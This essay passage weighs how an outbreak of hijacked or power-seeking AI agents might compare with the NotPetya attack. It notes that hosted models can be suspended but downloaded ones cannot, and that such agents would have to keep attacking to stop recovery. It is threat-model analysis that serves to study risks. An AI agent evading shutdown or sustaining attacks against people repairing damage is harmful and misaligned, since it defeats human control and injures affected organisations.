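Defenders would have an advantage they lacked against NotPetya in 2017. NotPetya ran on its victims' own computers, and no company could turn it off everywhere. Many agents depend on a model that runs on its developer's servers, so a developer that recognised an outbreak could suspend the service, though this would disrupt every customer at once. Suspending the service would not stop agents that run on a downloaded model.

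In one step of Carlsmith's argument, power-seeking systems do more than $1 trillion of damage. That is about a hundred times the White House estimate of NotPetya's cost, and still well short of humanity permanently losing power. NotPetya destroyed almost all the servers that controlled access to Maersk's network, but a copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that office offline, and the company rebuilt its systems in about ten days. NotPetya did not adapt when its victims began to recover. To prevent such a recovery, hijacked agents would have to keep attacking while people repaired the damage.
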